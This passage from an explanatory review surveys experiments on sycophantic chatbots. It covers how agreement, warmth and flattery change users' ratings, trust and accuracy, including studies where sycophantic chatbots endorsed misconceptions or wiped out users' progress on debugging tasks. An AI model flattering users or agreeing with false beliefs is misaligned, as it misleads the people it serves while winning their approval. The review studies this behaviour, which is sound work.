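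Participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% of those with the baseline, although the evidence for differences among the four versions was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Some of these participants may have learned that a question was harder than they had thought, which would be a good reason to be less confident but might not make for a satisfying conversation.

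In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. An AI grader that was not told which version had given the feedback scored the final drafts an average of 0.3 points higher than the first drafts, on a scale from 0 to 5. The final quality did not differ significantly between versions, although the accuracy-first version led people to add more words than the mildly sycophantic one did. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since 64% of participants described their written English as advanced.

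### Reward or penalty

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that did include a neutral chatbot. The researchers had GPT-4o write a reply without instructions to take a side, then used the model again to remove any remaining validation or affirmation. They instructed the agreeing chatbot to support the user's views. Both chatbots had the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style, so this comparison isolates the effect of agreement better than Naveed and Fain's does.

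In one experiment, 391 participants discussed a personal situation with one of these chatbots and rated the support it gave them.

| Type of support | Advantage of the agreeing chatbot over the neutral one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.73 |
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.54 |
| Certainty: confidence and clarity about next steps | 0.39 |
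| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | 0.07 |

The first three differences were significant and the last was not. Of these measures, informational support is the closest to information quality, and agreement barely affected it. With this many participants, the margin of error is about 0.2 standard deviations, so a small increase from agreement remains possible but a large one is unlikely. People evidently felt better supported by the agreeing chatbot but did not think it gave them better information.

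A longer experiment found a broader advantage for agreement. For three weeks, 1,364 participants either discussed everyday dilemmas with an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot or were in a control group without one. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm. Participants found conversations with the agreeing chatbot more helpful than those with the other two and were more inclined to act on its advice. Agreement therefore improves some ratings, but someone who felt understood could call a conversation helpful without learning anything from it.

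When 500 other participants tried all three chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeing one, more than the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were not significantly more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who chose another to say that theirs gave the most objective advice. This seems to contradict the experiments in which participants called agreeing chatbots objective or unbiased. The results may differ because participants in this experiment could compare all three chatbots, and one-sidedness may be easier to notice next to a chatbot that raises objections. However, they were explaining their own choices, so their answers do not show that participants in general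 considered the challenging chatbot more objective.

The measured effect of agreement on people's judgement may also depend on whether the comparison is neutral or disapproving. In a further experiment with 1,099 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the agreeing chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues had found that affirmed participants were much surer they were right than participants who met with disapproval. The two teams asked different questions, so both results can be true, but part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may have come from disapproval making people doubt themselves.

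The evidence so far suggests that people feel more supported and understood by chatbots that agree with them, and sometimes rate those conversations as more helpful. The experiments do not show that people also rate the information more highly. The comparison with a neutral chatbot that came closest to measuring this found no significant difference, and participants were not asked directly in any of these experiments how accurate the chatbot's answers were.

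A penalty for disagreement is plausible but equally unproven. The bias ratings in the political experiments suggest one, as do the low ratings for Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version, but a blunt manner could also explain those low ratings. The higher ratings for quality in Cheng and colleagues' study and for competence in Eder and colleagues' study could come from either a reward for agreement or a penalty for disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues had the conditions needed to measure both, but they planned their main comparisons around the agreeing chatbot, and those comparisons measure the reward. The penalty would be the difference in ratings between their neutral and challenging chatbots.

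## Ratings when the question has a right answer

When a question has a right answer, researchers can test whether people prefer a false reply that agrees with the user to a true one that doesn't. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white sugar. The chatbots they used are long out of date, but people in the study had a direct choice between agreement and truth.

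### Choosing between agreement and a correction

About half the misconceptions came from a podcast about health fads and from TruthfulQA, a test based on common falsehoods. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked them with the help of web searches and GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues accept that some of the statements may be true after all. In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. There were three kinds of reply:

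- A bare correction, written by a person, tells the user that the claim is wrong and gives no details.
- An explained correction also says why the claim is wrong.
- A sycophantic reply agrees with the claim and argues for it.

An early version of Claude wrote the explained corrections and the sycophantic replies. To make the sycophantic replies more convincing, the researchers had the model write 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that scored highest on a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The test was demanding because few false replies in everyday use are selected this way.

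Five crowdworkers then judged each pair, choosing between the explained correction and the sycophantic reply without being able to look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels, using the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true. The claim that 5G caused the coronavirus was in the easiest level.

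The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually rated the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Both kinds of correction told the user that the claim was wrong, so the explanation seems to have mattered a great deal. These ratings came from a model rather than directly from people, although its training data included people's choices.

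The crowdworkers were judging replies that agreed with somebody else's misconceptions, so their choices are better evidence of whether they could recognise a falsehood than of whether they liked agreement. They may have done worse on the harder misconceptions because they knew less about them. Some of them presumably believed the misconceptions too, so the sycophantic reply also agreed with them, but we can't tell from their preferences how often this happened. They could also have preferred a reply for its tone or detail without thinking it was more accurate.

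### Working with an agreeable assistant

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied people who held the mistaken beliefs themselves. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and gave them two programs to fix, each with four planted errors. One program trained a model to identify people with high incomes, and the other trained one to judge the quality of wine. Participants wrote down what they thought was wrong and then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with a chatbot's help. They used a more sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

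Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model with access to the solutions checked the participant's message for misconceptions and passed any it found to the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot had no further instructions and tended to correct these misconceptions, while the other was told to be sycophantic. When a question contained no misconception, the two chatbots' answers did not differ significantly in accuracy.

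Bo and colleagues scored the repaired models with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and calculated how much of the possible improvement each participant had achieved:

improvement = (participant's F1 − starting F1) / (fully repaired F1 − starting F1)

The average was 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the more sycophantic one, and the 5% was not significantly better than making no progress. Participants asked the two chatbots similar questions and relied on them about equally often, but they spent more of their time following bad advice with the more sycophantic one. One participant received code for a misconceived fix, took this as a sign of being on the right track, and sent several more messages trying to make it run.

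Despite the difference in results, participants did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference. Another five mentioned differences like formatting or depth of explanation, and seven described something related to sycophancy. Bo and colleagues had not told them to expect a difference.

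Participants had some sense that the work had gone better with the less sycophantic chatbot. They gave higher ratings to their own improvement and engagement when using it, and to its help in considering alternative ideas. But they did not always attribute the difference to the chatbot. One participant who thought they had done worse with the more sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions.

A study of 24 people can reliably detect only fairly large differences, so it could have missed a slight preference for either chatbot. The three significant differences are not very strong evidence, because their p-values were 0.02 to 0.04 and participants gave eight ratings. Still, a chatbot that wipes out nearly all of people's progress ought to get a much lower score for reliability, and there is no sign that it did.

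One participant's reaction fits the idea that people mistake agreement for accuracy. They told the less sycophantic chatbot that their model could not be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that do not apply to new cases) because it used only six features. The chatbot correctly disagreed. The participant ignored its suggested fix and later rated it low on reliability, because they still believed that overfitting might not be the problem. Yet in the interview they said that this chatbot focused more on "the truth and reality".

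### When the agreement is obvious

In an online experiment with 100 participants, a sycophantic chatbot lost trust. Half the participants used the standard version of ChatGPT, and the other half used a version instructed to give sycophantic answers. Each person answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. They guessed first and gave a final answer after they had a chance to consult the chatbot, which was required for the first question and optional for the other two. They could not consult anything else, but half of each group learned the correct answer after each question.

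With the standard version, 47 of 50 participants used the chatbot and followed its answer all three times, compared with 29 of 50 with the sycophantic version. Questionnaire ratings of trust rose in the standard group and fell in the sycophantic group, though no item fell by more than one point on a five-point scale.

People lost trust in the chatbot even without seeing the right answers. Of the 29 who kept following the sycophantic version, 16 never learned the correct answers and 13 did. With about 25 people in each half, that difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 16, 15 said that the chatbot's answers were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them. Following a chatbot they distrusted was not necessarily inconsistent, because following one that agrees with your guess only means keeping your guess.

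This is what people would do if they treated agreement as evidence about the source and then realised that the source agreed with everyone. They could easily have realised it, because the chatbot's sycophancy was heavily exaggerated, and some participants attributed this to the instructions they had been asked to give it. The agreement in Bo and colleagues' experiment was much harder to spot because it came as plausible technical advice.

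The tasks also differed in how committed people were to their own answers. Someone who guesses that Napoleon died in June is probably asking because they don't know, so "Yes, June" is a disappointing reply. Students who have studied a program and written down a theory about it may be more willing to hear that they are right. The trivia experiment also can't show whether people distrusted the agreement itself or the errors that came with it, since the sycophantic version endorsed wrong guesses and the standard version could correct them.

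### True examples that mislead

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without making any false statements. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths tested this with a number puzzle that psychologists have used since 1960. The 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people who see 2-4-6 think of something narrower, such as even numbers that increase by two.

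The sequence 8-10-12 fits both the true rule and the narrower guess, so a participant who receives it from the chatbot has a correct example but is no closer to the answer. A sequence such as 14-4-18 would show that the guess is wrong.

Batista and Griffiths describe the difference with a model of a user who reasons by Bayes' rule. An honest chatbot draws its examples from the true rule, whatever the user has guessed. For each possible rule h, the user adds up how well it predicts the examples:

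score of h = log P(h after the first example) + sum of log P(each new example, if h is true)

With enough honest examples, the true rule gets the best score, as long as the user has considered it. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its examples from the user's current guess. The user does not know this and updates as if the examples were honest, so the guess scores better with every round.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the puzzle uses only the ten even numbers from 2 to 20, and a number can appear more than once. There are 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, but only eight in which the numbers increase by two. If the narrow rule is true, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 is 1 in 8. If the broad rule is true, it is 1 in 1,000. Seeing the sequence therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow rule by 125. The user wrongly assumes that the chatbot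 picked the sequence at random. If it had, this reasoning would be sound, because a random sequence of even numbers would break the narrow rule more than 99% of the time.

Suppose 95% of users begin with a wrong guess and 5% with the right one. The model predicts that a sycophantic chatbot, by giving each user examples that suit their own guess, will make every user more certain but leave the shares at 95% and 5% on average, however long the conversations last.

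In the experiment, different groups received different kinds of examples from GPT-5.1.

| Sequences the chatbot offered | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 offered by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

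Participants with random examples found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. More participants dropped out of the group with random examples than out of the others, perhaps because the puzzle was more frustrating. Even if all the dropouts would have failed, this group would still have done much better than the default one.

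The planned comparisons gave weaker results. Participants whose chatbot contradicted their guesses did not find the rule significantly more often than those whose chatbot confirmed them, and their advantage over the default group was only borderline significant. An example that contradicts a guess may not be enough if it still fits a similar wrong rule. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increasing by two" but not "increasing even numbers", while a random sequence could rule out both.

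In another group, the chatbot was told to validate participants' thinking enthusiastically but not which sequences to offer. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so the praise did not make people do worse than they did with the default chatbot. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise.

Asking people to rate each statement would not reveal this problem, because every sequence the default chatbot offered could be a correct example of the rule. The problem is what the chatbot left out. A reader can detect that only by comparing the chatbot's examples with those an impartial source would have given, and few users can do so. The problem also arises outside number puzzles. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky in which people often searched for something like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". A chatbot could answer with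 five well-supported risks and no benefits, and a user could reasonably rate each sentence as accurate.

Participants rated their confidence in their own guesses, but the experiment did not measure what they thought of the chatbot. The ratings suggest that a chatbot that never challenges a guess can leave people more satisfied with a wrong answer, but people may become surer of their own theory without thinking any better of the chatbot. The puzzle was also abstract and had no real consequences. Someone trying to understand a worrying symptom might look harder for other explanations, or cling more tightly to the one they hoped was true.

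### Diagnoses that match a first guess

In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' study of diagnosis, participants became more confident in their diagnosis when it was confirmed, but when it was contradicted, their confidence fell by an average of only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers interpret this imbalance as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes.

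This average combines two groups. Participants who switched to the AI's diagnosis were 0.24 points more confident in it than they had been in their own. Those who kept their own diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident, a much smaller change than the 0.96-point rise after confirmation.

The second group's behavior is harder to explain as reasonable inference. In the earlier example with experts and guessers, a user who is 80% sure of a claim becomes 90% sure after an agreeing reply and 63% sure after a disagreeing one. This user should therefore lose more confidence from disagreement than they gain from agreement. The participants who kept their diagnosis showed the opposite pattern, as they would if they had discounted unwelcome advice. However, the people who ignored the AI may have been those who trusted it least, and they might have gained little confidence from its agreement either.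 The study does not classify participants by their general trust in AI, so this explanation remains possible.

The recommendations came in either a human-like or a machine-like voice. Participants found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy, but the type of voice did not significantly change how they responded to agreement or contradiction.

People with professional training also favour advice that matches their own first judgement. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students a mock AI system's recommendations about a patient's diagnosis and how urgently the patient needed care. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when they matched their initial diagnosis, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that did not match.

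That scepticism could protect patients when an experienced clinician rejects an AI's mistake, or harm them when the clinician rejects a correct second opinion. If clinicians' trust depends on whether the AI agrees with them, they will do both. The AI will also have the least influence when they most need it, because they are wrong and it is right.

Experts can take an AI's agreement as support even when both are wrong. In *When two wrongs don't make a right*, the pathology study mentioned earlier, 28 trained experts followed the AI more closely when its estimates matched their own flawed ones. Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect, which is surprising if people rely on agreement mainly to save effort.

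### Agreement and correctness in one experiment

None of these experiments asked people to rate the accuracy of each reply, although participants in the trivia experiment commented on how accurate the chatbot's answers were in general.

| Experiment | What participants judged or did | What researchers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Chose the reply they preferred | Whether the reply was true |
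| Bo and colleagues | Rated the chatbot's helpfulness and reliability | Participants' beliefs and the repaired program |
| Trivia experiment | Rated their trust and decided whether to keep using the chatbot | The answers to the questions |
| Batista and Griffiths | Rated confidence in their own guess | Whether they found the rule |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Rated confidence in their own diagnosis and could change it | Whether the advice matched their first choice |
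| Bashkirova and Krpan | Trusted and accepted advice to varying degrees | Whether the advice matched their first diagnosis |

No experiment in the table fully crossed agreement with correctness either. Doing so would require both agreeing and disagreeing replies for users who are right and also for users who are wrong. Bo and colleagues, for example, did not instruct either chatbot to contradict a participant who was right. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had the AI contradict every participant half the time, whatever they had chosen. This could have produced all four combinations if the researchers had also scored the diagnoses for correctness. They suggest crossing agreement with correctness in future research, using medically validated cases.

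To see what the users who are right would add, suppose that agreement raises a reply's accuracy rating by *a* points and correctness raises it by *c* points, and that a question has only two possible answers. The advantage of the agreeing reply is then:

- for users who are wrong: *a* − *c*, because the agreeing reply is false and the disagreeing one is true
- for users who are right: *a* + *c*, because the agreeing reply is also the true one

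Users rate a wrong reply that agrees with them above a correct reply that disagrees only if the effect of agreement (*a*) is larger than the effect of correctness (*c*). Suppose users who are wrong rate agreeing replies 0.4 points higher, and users who are right rate them 1.0 points higher (invented figures). Then *a* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.3. If researchers studied only the users who are wrong, they would see the 0.4 difference but couldn't tell whether correctness had affected the ratings at all. The calculation assumes that the two effects add together and that both groups are equally confident, so researchers would also need to record users' confidence before showing them the reply.

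The questions must be ones that people often get wrong while believing they are right. Asking for the capital of France would not work, because almost every user would be correct. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers wrote 30 such questions, each with two possible answers. In a trial run, people answered 47% of them correctly but were 64% confident on average. A chatbot that always agreed would therefore be right about half the time. Since people did no better overall than guessing, those who chose the right answer may have known little more than those who chose the wrong one, which would make the two groups easier to compare.

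## Friendly manner, flattery and the point where they lower ratings

A chatbot can correct someone kindly or agree with them coldly, so researchers can test manner and agreement separately. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, a warmer style did not significantly affect quality ratings. But manner could matter more when people only want a fact, and it could change how they react to a chatbot that agrees with them.

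### Warmth before the user has an answer

*The Decision to Verify* tested warmth almost entirely apart from agreement, because the chatbot answered each question before participants had given an opinion it could agree with.

The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 gave them right answers to three and wrong answers to the other three. They could ask it more questions, search the web or try another AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

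To vary warmth, the researchers had a neutral version of the chatbot write the answers and a warm version rewrite them in a friendlier style, which kept the facts the same. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!", which praises the user and so is a small piece of validation. They also used emojis and emotional language, and ended with an offer to explore the topic together. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm to them.

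The researchers estimated how warmth changed the odds of each choice. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

| Choice | Warmth multiplied the odds by | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's answer, when it was wrong | 2.05 | 0.030 |
| The chatbot's answer, when it was right | 1.93 | 0.057 |
| The chatbot's answer, all questions | 1.60 | 0.077 |
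| The correct answer, when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.347 |
| The correct answer, all questions | 1.20 | 0.225 |

Only the first result is statistically significant. Someone with a 50% chance of going along with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one. The researchers think warmth matters most when the chatbot is wrong, because its answer then conflicts with other sources and leaves people unsure. But the estimate for right answers is almost the same size and only just misses significance. It seems simpler to suppose that warmth made people slightly more willing to accept any answer, which would be a change in response bias rather than in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This explanation is also tentative, because the effect across all questions was not significant.

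Warmth had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's answers. More people could accept the chatbot's wrong answers without a significant drop in accuracy, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

Warmth didn't significantly change how often people checked, either. Checking was mostly a matter of habit, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were more likely to put further questions to the same chatbot and less likely to look elsewhere. People also tended to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but they were not significantly more likely to do so when the chatbot was actually wrong.

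Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so checking may have affected trust as well as the other way round. Some may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes.

Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained how they decided whether to trust it. Four saw its cheerfulness as a reason to distrust it, and three saw it as a reason to trust it.

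### Chatbots with agreeable personalities

Other researchers have given chatbots a whole personality. In *Robots with Attitudes*, Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) had 66 people each read one conversation in which a chatbot asks questions to guess a word someone has in mind. Half read a version with polite, relevant questions, and the rest read one in which the chatbot made snarky remarks and showed little interest in the game.

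Participants thought the agreeable chatbot was more intelligent. It averaged 0.47 on a slider where zero was neutral, compared with 0.25 for the disagreeable one. The difference may have little to do with friendliness, because the disagreeable chatbot was also uncooperative, and getting in the way of a simple game could reasonably make it seem less intelligent. Without a polite but neutral version, we can't tell whether people were rewarding the first chatbot or penalising the second. The groups had only 33 people each, and intelligence ratings are at best an indirect measure of whether a particular answer is right.

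The result also did not clearly carry over to a robot. In a second experiment, 63 people drew pictures for a robot with one of the same two personalities to guess. They liked the agreeable robot much more and felt safer with it, but Becker and colleagues report no significant difference in how intelligent people thought it was. The robot guessed an average of 6.6 out of 12 drawings when it was agreeable and 6.4 when it was not, which was also not a significant difference.

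The effect of an agreeable manner may depend on the user's personality. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) cites research by Völkel and Kaya (2021) in which people with agreeable personalities responded more positively to chatbots that used agreeable language. This language included cheerful words such as "nice", but also expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure", which can make an answer more convincing even without a friendly manner. People may also respond positively to a chatbot without thinking it is accurate.

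### When a friendly chatbot also agrees

Sun and Wang varied friendliness and agreement in a two-by-two experiment, which let them see whether people react differently to agreement when it comes from a friendly chatbot. They had 224 Americans each discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots, all running on GPT-4o with the same background articles. Two chatbots were friendly and two were neutral. In each pair, one chatbot kept a balanced view throughout, while the other started balanced and then moved towards the participant's opinion.

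They chose self-driving cars because opinion was evenly split. In a pilot survey, 45% of people were positive about them and 40% negative.

After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale.

| Perceived authenticity | Friendly chatbot | Neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the participant's opinion | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Kept a balanced view | 4.03 | 3.71 |
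| Effect of adapting | −0.48 | +0.38 |

Adapting made the friendly chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

interaction = −0.48 − 0.38 = −0.86

The interaction was significant (p = 0.033), but each effect on its own is less certain. Sun and Wang call the drop for the friendly chatbot significant, but their standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.55 points, which is larger than the drop. The rise for the neutral chatbot has a similar margin.

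The authenticity score was based on whether participants agreed that the responses felt artificial, that the messages seemed insincere, and that the chatbot was pretending something to please its users. A low score therefore comes close to meaning that they had noticed the flattery. One participant wrote that the chatbot seemed "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a "yes man". Another complained that it agreed with everything she said and added little information. But one took the agreement as a compliment, thinking the chatbot had come round to his view because he was making good points.

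It is less clear what happened to trust. Sun and Wang conclude that adapting lowered trust in the friendly chatbot and raised it in the neutral one, but they reached this conclusion through a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between:

indirect effect on trust = effect on authenticity × change in trust per point of authenticity

Their closest measure to perceived accuracy is "cognitive trust", which covers whether the chatbot seems reliable, informed and expert. They estimated the interaction's indirect effect on it at −0.16. Dividing by −0.86 gives about 0.19 points of trust per point of authenticity. Through authenticity, then, adapting would lower trust in the friendly chatbot by about 0.09 points and raise trust in the neutral one by about 0.07, both tiny changes on a seven-point scale. People rated trust and authenticity after the same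 conversation, so they might also have called a chatbot authentic because they already trusted it.

However, the adapting chatbots provoked less reactance, the irritation and fault-finding that people show when they feel pushed. Participants who showed less reactance had higher cognitive trust. The estimated gain in trust from lower reactance was 0.25 points, more than the friendly chatbot lost by seeming fake. The experiment therefore does not establish that trust in the friendly, adapting chatbot fell overall.

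The adapting and balanced chatbots also differed less than the design suggests. When asked whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, participants rated the adapting ones 4.58 out of 7 and the balanced ones 4.01. The instructions for adapting also included complimenting the user's contributions, so they mixed agreement with validation. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), a news item about the later published version, describes the friendly manner as "complimentary", with reassurance as well as praise. The result may therefore come from combining compliments with agreement, and a chatbot that was simply kind might not have been rated lower for agreeing.

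The balanced, friendly chatbot also received some warm comments. One participant felt it had "pleasantly countered" his arguments, and another liked that it acknowledged her side and gave her other viewpoints. A friendly manner can apparently make disagreement easier to take, although the evidence here is only a few voluntary comments.

### More agreement than usual

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested the effect of making an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Depending on the task, they then decided without a chatbot, after talking to a baseline chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one. The sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people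 feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

Even with the baseline chatbot, an average of 62% of the considerations raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% with the more sycophantic version. Most of the 249 researchers in a separate survey predicted that such a chatbot would strengthen people's existing leanings.

In fact, the baseline chatbot pulled people back. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this with the gap between two groups:

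gap = average choice of people leaning one way − average choice of people leaning the other way

Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. With the baseline chatbot, it shrank by 0.22, to about 0.81. With the more sycophantic chatbot, it was about 1.00, which was not significantly different from having no chatbot. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the baseline chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

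A chatbot can lean towards the user's view and still be informative by raising some points on the other side. Someone about to invest everything in shares has probably already thought of the possible gains, so one sentence about the risk could affect them more than three more reasons to go ahead. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the chatbot's effect on choices better than its level of flattery did, so the arguments seem to have mattered more than the compliments.

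Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower.

| Rating | More sycophantic version, compared with baseline | GPT-5.2, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share who would use the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

Extra sycophancy had only a borderline significant effect on willingness to use the chatbot again. Its other two effects were significant, but mainly because there were about 10,000 conversations, and a drop of 0.03 points is too small for anyone to notice. Using the newer model made more difference on every measure. The safest reading is that people got no benefit from the extra agreement, and there is only slight evidence that they disliked it.

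Cheng and colleagues found much higher ratings for chatbots that affirmed the user. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, that study's comparison chatbot disapproved of the user's conduct, while their own already took the user's side. Suppose people rate a disapproving chatbot 3.0 for usefulness on average, a baseline one 3.6 and a very agreeable one 3.5 (these numbers are invented). The first experiment would find that agreeable chatbots score 0.5 points higher than disapproving ones, and the second that extra agreeableness lowers ratings by 0.1 points, even though people had the same preferences in both.

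The tasks may also explain some of the difference. People describing a quarrel with a friend may want support, while people estimating a tax bill for a bonus want the right figure. The more sycophantic version also gave them fewer opposing considerations, so they may have found it less useful because they learned less from it, not because they disliked being agreed with.

### How people notice flattery

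If ratings fall because people see through a chatbot, they first have to notice what it is doing. Rehani and colleagues tested what people can perceive while developing the Social Sycophancy Scale. In three studies with 877 participants in total, people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. Their answers fell into three groups, which became the parts of an eight-item questionnaire:

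- Uncritical agreement: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint and did not disagree or question assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flattered too much, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: it was enthusiastic about the conversation and about talking with the user.

These correspond roughly to agreement, validation and warmth, although someone can be excited without being kind. Participants gave higher scores on all three to chatbots instructed to agree and flatter than to chatbots instructed to challenge the user. So readers can tell the two apart when the contrast is this large, but a small increase in flattery would be harder to spot.

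Excitement was associated with favourable impressions of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. This suggests that people can enjoy enthusiasm and dislike flattery from the same chatbot. But part of the negative association comes from the wording, because the items on obsequiousness include "excessive flattery", and "excessive" is already a criticism. Participants were also reading someone else's conversation, and flattery may be easier to recognise when it is aimed at another person.

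For accounts by people who were themselves the target, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, turned to Reddit. They searched a large ChatGPT forum for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users described several ways of noticing it:

- They recognised stock praise. One user complained about technical answers that always began by admiring the question.
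- They tested the chatbot on something they knew. One proposed bad business ideas for a startup and found that it supported them all.
- They compared its answer with other chatbots, search results or books.
- They noticed that it changed its answer when they asked the question differently.

Users can easily see praise in an opening line, whatever the topic. They can recognise unwarranted agreement only if they know the idea was bad, and people asking for advice often don't know that. Changed answers are also ambiguous, because chatbots can vary their answers at random and a reversal is sometimes a justified correction. A chatbot that agrees without compliments could therefore escape notice more easily than one that praises every question, which would fit the pattern in Sun and Wang's authenticity ratings.

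The Reddit posts can't show how common it is for users to notice flattery, because people who never noticed it had no reason to write about it and the search terms selected posts on the subject. When Bo and colleagues asked students about two chatbots they had just used, half had noticed no difference, although one was much more sycophantic. Not all the Reddit users objected to flattery. Noshin and colleagues found that some people coping with trauma, mental health problems or isolation actively looked for affirming replies.

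Knowing in general that AI can flatter people may not help much either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI were affected by the baseline chatbot about as much as people who did not.

### Do ratings rise and then fall?

Several of these results suggest that ratings might rise as a chatbot becomes more agreeable, reach a peak and then fall. The simplest formula for such a curve is:

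rating = a + b × agreeableness − c × agreeableness²

If b and c are both positive, the peak is at b / 2c. An experiment with two chatbots can only show which one people rate higher, so it can't reveal a peak. Revealing one takes at least three chatbots, but a curve of this kind fits any three averages exactly. To test the shape, researchers need at least four levels of friendliness or flattery, with some on either side of the supposed peak.

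| Experiment | Versions along the scale | What happened to ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving, affirming | Quality rose |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, support ratings | Neutral, agreeing | Emotional support rose, informational support did not change significantly |
| Naveed and Fain | Four, from accuracy-first to strongly sycophantic | Rose up to the baseline, then flat |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Baseline, more sycophantic | Fell very slightly |
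| Trivia experiment | Standard, exaggeratedly sycophantic | Trust fell |
| Sun and Wang | Balanced or adapting, each friendly or neutral | Authenticity rose or fell, depending on manner |

A curve that rises and then levels off fits the first three rows at least as well as a curve with a peak. Only Naveed and Fain tested as many as four versions, and they found no significant fall. Their versions also differed in warmth, length and confidence, so they don't isolate the effect of agreement.

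The trivia experiment shows the clearest fall in ratings, but people may have lost trust because of the chatbot's errors. The drop in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is too small to show much of a downward slope. Combining the studies into one curve would not help, because participants rated different things and a chatbot that counts as agreeable in one study may be less agreeable than the baseline in another.

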